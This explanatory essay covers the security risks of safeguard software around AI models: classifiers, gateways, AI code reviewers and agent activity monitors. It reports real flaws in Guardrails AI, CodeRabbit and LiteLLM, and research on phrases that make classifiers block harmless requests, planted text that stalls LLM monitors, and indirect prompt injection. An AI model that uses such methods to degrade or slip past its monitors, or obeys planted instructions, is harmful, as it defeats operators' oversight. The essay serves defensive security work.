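Larger data sets would not settle the matter on their own. A company such as Microsoft can compare infection rates on millions of computers with and without working antivirus software. But people who let their antivirus lapse may also neglect other updates, which would make the software look more useful than it is. Some malware switches off antivirus software, so a computer may be unprotected because it is infected.

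Insurance claims have a similar problem, because companies that buy an expensive endpoint tool may also have more security staff and better backups, which could explain a lower rate of claims. Companies may also buy the tool because attackers often target them, which could explain a higher rate. Counts of attacks on edge devices, such as Verizon's, include break-ins that began at a firewall or VPN gateway but not those the device prevented.

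The fairest comparison would assign the tool at random. A company with 20,000 laptops that planned to add an endpoint tool could install it on a randomly chosen half and wait a year before installing it on the rest. All the laptops would keep their built-in protection, so the company would learn the effect of the extra tool. If attackers broke into one laptop in a thousand each year through the tool, the company could expect about ten such break-ins, although it might not detect them all.

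Even this trial would probably not include an outage like CrowdStrike's, so the company would have to estimate that risk separately, based on the vendor's record and how it releases updates.

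## Safeguard components around AI systems

Organisations now put protective software around AI models, much as they put firewalls around networks. These AI safeguard components screen, log, route or limit what goes into a model or comes out of it. One example is the LiteLLM gateway, in which attackers hid credential-stealing code in March 2026.

These components are much newer than antivirus software, so there is less evidence of how they fail. To estimate the risk a component adds, it helps to ask what untrusted input it reads, what authority it has, who can change it, and how fast a change spreads.

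### The main components

An input classifier scores a request before the model answers it, and an output classifier scores the answer. Microsoft runs both kinds on its Azure cloud service. They check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Azure blocks anything rated medium or high.

A guardrail library does similar checks, but programmers build it into their own application. An AI gateway usually holds an organisation's keys to its AI providers. An AI code reviewer uses a model to check each proposed change to a software project and posts comments about bugs and security flaws.

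An AI agent is a model that can act by running programs, clicking on web pages or sending messages. An activity monitor decides whether each action may go ahead. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to build a monitor. Fixed rules are fast and predictable but cannot take context into account. A trained classifier recognises known kinds of attack. A language model can read the agent's whole history and reason about the next step, but it is slower and costs more. According to the paper, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use language models to approve actions automatically.

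| Component | Untrusted input | Authority | Who can change it, and how far a change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Prompts, documents and the model's answers | Blocks a request or an answer | The provider, for all customers; the customer, for its own applications |
| Guardrail library | The same text, and sometimes configuration files | Usually everything the surrounding application can do | The library's maintainers, as applications update; anyone who can edit the configuration |
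| AI gateway | Every request, including those without a valid key | Keys to AI providers and control of the traffic | The maintainers, through new versions; administrators, for all traffic at once |
| AI code reviewer | Code from anyone who can propose a change | Read access to projects, and often write access | The vendor, for all customers at once if it hosts the service |
| Activity monitor | Whatever the agent has read and done | Allows or blocks the agent's next action | The operator, for every agent that shares the monitor |

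The components differ most in their authority. A classifier needs only the text it scores, while a gateway needs keys to work.

Microsoft lets a customer attach one filter configuration to several deployments, so a mistaken threshold could affect all of them. For OpenAI's models on Azure, only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn the filters off completely, which should also limit what an intruder can do with an unapproved customer's account.

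### Code execution in the Guardrails AI library

In September 2024 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed CVE-2024-45858, a flaw in the guardrail library Guardrails AI. The library could load its settings from an XML file, and it passed some of the file's values to Python's eval function, which runs text as code. An attacker who persuaded someone to load a malicious file could therefore run code on that person's computer (HiddenLayer, *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file*, 2024).

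The hostile text came from a configuration file, so checking every prompt would not have helped. The library also did not need eval to read its settings, because Python has another function that reads plain values, such as numbers and lists, without running code.

The flaw scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity. It did not score higher partly because the victim had to load the file. HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, but OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), a copy of the public vulnerability record, extends the range to 0.5.10. The wider range is the safer guide for anyone still using an old version.

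### CodeRabbit's analysis tools

CodeRabbit's AI code reviewer was more dangerous because it both read code from strangers and had write access to its customers' repositories, where their projects' code is stored online. Besides its AI model, it ran dozens of ordinary analysis tools on proposed changes. One of them, Rubocop, checks programs written in Ruby and lets a project add extensions, which are themselves programs.

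A proposed change could include an extension, and CodeRabbit's server would run it. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how Amiet tested this for the security company Kudelski Security. He needed only a free trial account and his own repository.

CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, but it had deployed Rubocop outside it. Amiet's extension could read the server's environment variables, which held keys to OpenAI and Anthropic, a database password and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. With the private key, an attacker could act as CodeRabbit in any GitHub repository where a customer had installed the app. The attacker could then copy private code, change it, or replace the files the project offered for download.

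The key probably gave access to between 80,000 and 1 million GitHub repositories. The lower figure comes from CodeRabbit's GitHub app, which had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository. The upper figure, which Amiet gives as the number exposed, is CodeRabbit's own count of the repositories it reviewed, and he notes that it probably included some on other platforms. He tried the key on only a few repositories, to avoid disrupting the service.

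CodeRabbit's AI reviewer posted a comment warning that the change contained a critical security risk, but the warning made no difference because the service's own server was already running the extension.

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) states that the company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced its credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, though outsiders cannot check this. Its response was far quicker than Sophos's in 2012.

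At least one other AI code reviewer, Qodo Merge, had similar problems. Kudelski Security found that an attacker could comment on a proposed change to obtain a token that let them modify the repository. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms a flaw in its Git integration that could let an outsider run code, and says the researcher who demonstrated it reached sensitive credentials. Like CodeRabbit, Qodo found no sign that criminals had used its flaw. Amiet wrote in August 2025 that other vendors he had contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

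### The key check in LiteLLM's gateway

A gateway checks a caller's key before granting access, so anyone who can reach the gateway can send input to this check. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in its gateway's key check, CVE-2026-42208. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the gateway put the caller's text directly into the database query it used to look up the key. A caller without a valid key could therefore send text that changed what the query did.

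Engineers call this error SQL injection, after the language used for database queries. It closely resembles the flaw in Barracuda's email gateway, which put a file name into a command. The remedy is also similar. A program can send the value separately from the query, so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

An SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Attackers began trying to exploit it about 36 hours after it appeared in a public advisory database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), which cites the security company Sysdig. They looked for the database tables that hold keys to AI providers. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* adds that an attacker might have been able to alter the data.

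LiteLLM had learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme and released a fix before publishing its advisory. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, the last version before the malicious releases of March. An organisation that had pinned 1.82.6 avoided the March attack but was exposed to this flaw until it changed the pin.

### Blocking harmless requests

An attacker can also use a working safeguard to deny service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched automatically for short phrases that would make a classifier reject almost any request. Phrases of about 30 characters made Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier block more than 97% of harmless test requests.

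The attacker has to get such a phrase into the victim's requests, and the paper suggests doing this by altering the prompt template, the standard text that an application adds to whatever the user types. Someone who can edit files on a user's computer could usually do worse, although repeated refusals may be harder to trace than a crash.

Without access to the model's internals, the researchers could still block about 85% of requests to Llama Guard 3 when the phrase came at the beginning or end. The attack was much less effective on GPT-4o, where they tested it against the model's own trained refusals and blocked less than 16% of requests. Newer classifiers were not safer: averaged over the seven set-ups in which the researchers could study the classifier's internals, the attack blocked about 76% of requests on the first Llama Guard and 93% on the third.

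*Llama Guard*'s weakness to such phrases would matter more if an attacker could supply them from outside. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack on systems that look up documents to help answer questions. The attacker plants a document containing a dangerous request, and the model then refuses to answer the user's innocent question. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer, only a way to add a document that the system will retrieve.

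Zhou and colleagues used planted text to slow activity monitors down. A monitor built on a language model usually works through a list of risks before it decides. The planted text resembled such a list, and the monitors treated it as more analysis to do. They produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, across eight models not used to develop the attack. Earlier methods, which tried to distract the model with puzzles, had increased the output by at most 20%.

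In one test, planted text in a coding project raised the time an agent spent on security checks from about 138 seconds per task to almost an hour. In another, several agents shared one monitor, and a single check took more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited about two minutes each, and the system completed 23.3% less work.

The largest figures overstate the typical effect. In the shared system, text planted through an agent's tools made the monitor take up to 148 times as long for one route, but the average increase for any route was at most about tenfold. For legal tasks, the monitor produced only 1.3 times as much text on average. The researchers set up all the tested systems themselves, so the results show that the attack is possible but not that criminals use it.

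### An illustration: a million requests a day

If a hypothetical gateway screens a million requests a day and its classifier is down 0.1% of the time, the downtime totals about 86 seconds a day and affects 1,000 requests. The gateway blocks those requests if it fails closed and passes them to the model unscreened if it fails open.

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. If the gateway failed open, it would let through an average of one harmful request a day, and if it failed closed, it would block 999 harmless ones. Failing open is clearly better for a service that suggests recipes, but with an agent that can make bank payments, one harmful request could do more harm than 999 short delays.

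The average is misleading if an attacker can cause the outage, because the attacker can then send harmful requests while the classifier is down. It also obscures long outages. A classifier that is down 0.1% of the time could be down for nearly nine hours straight once a year, which would affect 365,000 requests.

An intruder might take over the classifier through a bug in the code that reads attached files. If the classifier runs in the same process as the gateway, the intruder can read every AI provider key in that process's memory, and can also read and change the traffic. Copied keys keep working after the classifier is repaired, until someone revokes them.

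If the classifier instead runs in a separate sandbox with no keys or network connection, it receives one request at a time and returns only a score between 0 and 1. An intruder can still read incoming requests and give them false scores, so harmful requests may pass and harmless ones may be blocked. But the intruder cannot use the organisation's accounts with AI providers, and would find it hard to send the requests elsewhere. Restoring a clean copy stops the false scores, and engineers have no stolen keys to revoke.

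### How far the comparison with antivirus software holds

The flaws in Guardrails AI, CodeRabbit and LiteLLM were in ordinary code. Guardrails AI executed text it should only have read, CodeRabbit ran a tool outside its sandbox, and LiteLLM mixed data with instructions in a query. Engineers have known about these kinds of errors for decades, and each flaw had a definite fix. The lessons from antivirus software and security appliances apply almost directly to flaws of this kind.

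A classifier that returns only a score has a security advantage over antivirus software because it doesn't need the power to delete files or overrule an administrator. The gateway can block requests with only a few lines of code that don't need to interpret them.

A language model with tools is in a worse position than antivirus software, because anyone who writes text the model reads may be able to influence what it does. Microsoft calls instructions planted in such text "indirect attacks" and gives the example of a document containing instructions to publish an alarming post on the company's blog. A model that follows such instructions is a confused deputy, like the antivirus functions that Naceri manipulated in 2026.

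LiteLLM could repair its gateway by sending the caller's text separately from the query. Developers have no equally reliable way to do this with a language model, which receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* advises developers to mark where each document begins and ends so that the filter can check it for planted instructions. This improves detection, but the model still reads the document.

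A model's errors are also harder to repair. If a parser lacks a length check, a programmer can add one and test that the faulty file no longer causes harm. When a classifier rejects harmless requests, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Its makers can train it on the phrases that triggered the rejections, but other phrases may still trigger them, and the training may change how it classifies unrelated requests.

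Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried existing defences against their attack. The defences made the phrases less effective, but with two of them the classifier caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a more capable monitor sometimes reasoned for even longer, because it followed the planted list more closely.

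Operators should therefore patch the code around a model as they would any other software, but assume that the model itself will keep making some mistakes. The model is safest where its mistakes can do little damage. An activity monitor is a fairly good fit if it can only allow or block actions, but not if it can also edit files or send messages.

### Least privilege

CodeRabbit's GitHub app had permission to change the contents of a repository, which it did not need for posting comments. If an attacker took over a reviewer that could only read code and post comments, they could still leak private code but could not change it. Such a reviewer would be less convenient because it couldn't commit its own corrections. CodeRabbit had already prevented the app from editing the files that define a project's automatic GitHub workflows, so an attacker would have needed an existing weakness in a workflow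 to steal its secrets.

The company could also have kept its private key on a separate server that issued short-lived tokens, each for one repository. Amiet's extension would then have found a token for his own repository instead of the key. The company would have had to maintain this additional server, and every review would have depended on it.

A gateway needs its provider keys, but an organisation can give each application its own key with a spending limit. This reduces the bill a thief can run up by copying one key. However, administrators then have more keys to track and may overlook one that has leaked.

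### Isolation

Amiet thinks it is impossible to prevent every analysis tool from running hostile code, because CodeRabbit supports dozens of tools and their makers keep changing them. He recommends assuming that the tools will run it, and giving each one only the files it needs, no environment variables and, where possible, no network connection.

Isolation uses computing power and adds some delay, and a tool that downloads extra components will not work without a connection. In the illustration, an extra 5 milliseconds per request would hardly matter if the model took several seconds to answer, but it would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of quick checks.

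A sandbox also protects only against the programs running inside it. CodeRabbit had one but still exposed its keys because one tool ran outside it. The company now checks before each deployment that no service can bypass the sandbox, and has added alerts for unexpected network activity. These checks are probably more useful than another written rule, since the company already had one.

### Staged rollout

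An operator can first try a new classifier on a small share of requests. In the illustration, 1% of the traffic is 10,000 requests a day. If the old classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them and the new one 2%, wrongful blocks rise from about 100 to 200 a day, which is easy to notice. After one hour the counts would be about 4 and 8, a difference that could easily be chance. A useful trial therefore takes about a day, during which everyone else goes without the new protection.

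The trial is much less informative about missed harm. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the sample contains about 10 harmful requests a day. If the old classifier catches 9 of them and the new one catches 8, an operator may need weeks to be sure that detection has got worse, and someone has to find the missed requests first. A fixed test set of 1,000 harmful requests would show the change at once, but only for the kinds of harm in the set.

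The same precautions should apply to thresholds and settings. If an operator rolls out each new model in stages but changes the threshold everywhere at once, a faulty threshold can spread the same way CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's faulty files did.

### A chosen failure mode

According to Microsoft's documentation, if its content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the reply contains an error message, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. Failing open in this way suits most customers if outages are short and the possible harm is small, but developers who ignore the message may not realize they have accepted it. An application could instead fail closed by withholding the answer whenever it finds the message, though users would then see more errors.

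Customers can also give up some screening for speed. Microsoft's filter normally holds back part of an answer until it passes the check. *Content filtering* describes an optional mode that shows the text immediately and checks it afterwards. A warning about harmful text arrives within about 1,000 characters, so a user could read well over 100 words of it before the filter stops the answer.

If an agent's monitor is down, the operator could hold only the riskier actions. The agent might still read a public web page but have to wait before it sends money or deletes files. Simple rules could enforce this, although someone has to write them and update them as the agent gets new tools.

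Zhou and colleagues point out that when a monitor reaches its time limit without a verdict, the system must still either allow the action or block it. The operator can at least stop one agent from delaying the rest by giving each agent its own share of the monitor's capacity. This takes more computing power, because each share sits idle when its agent has no actions to check.
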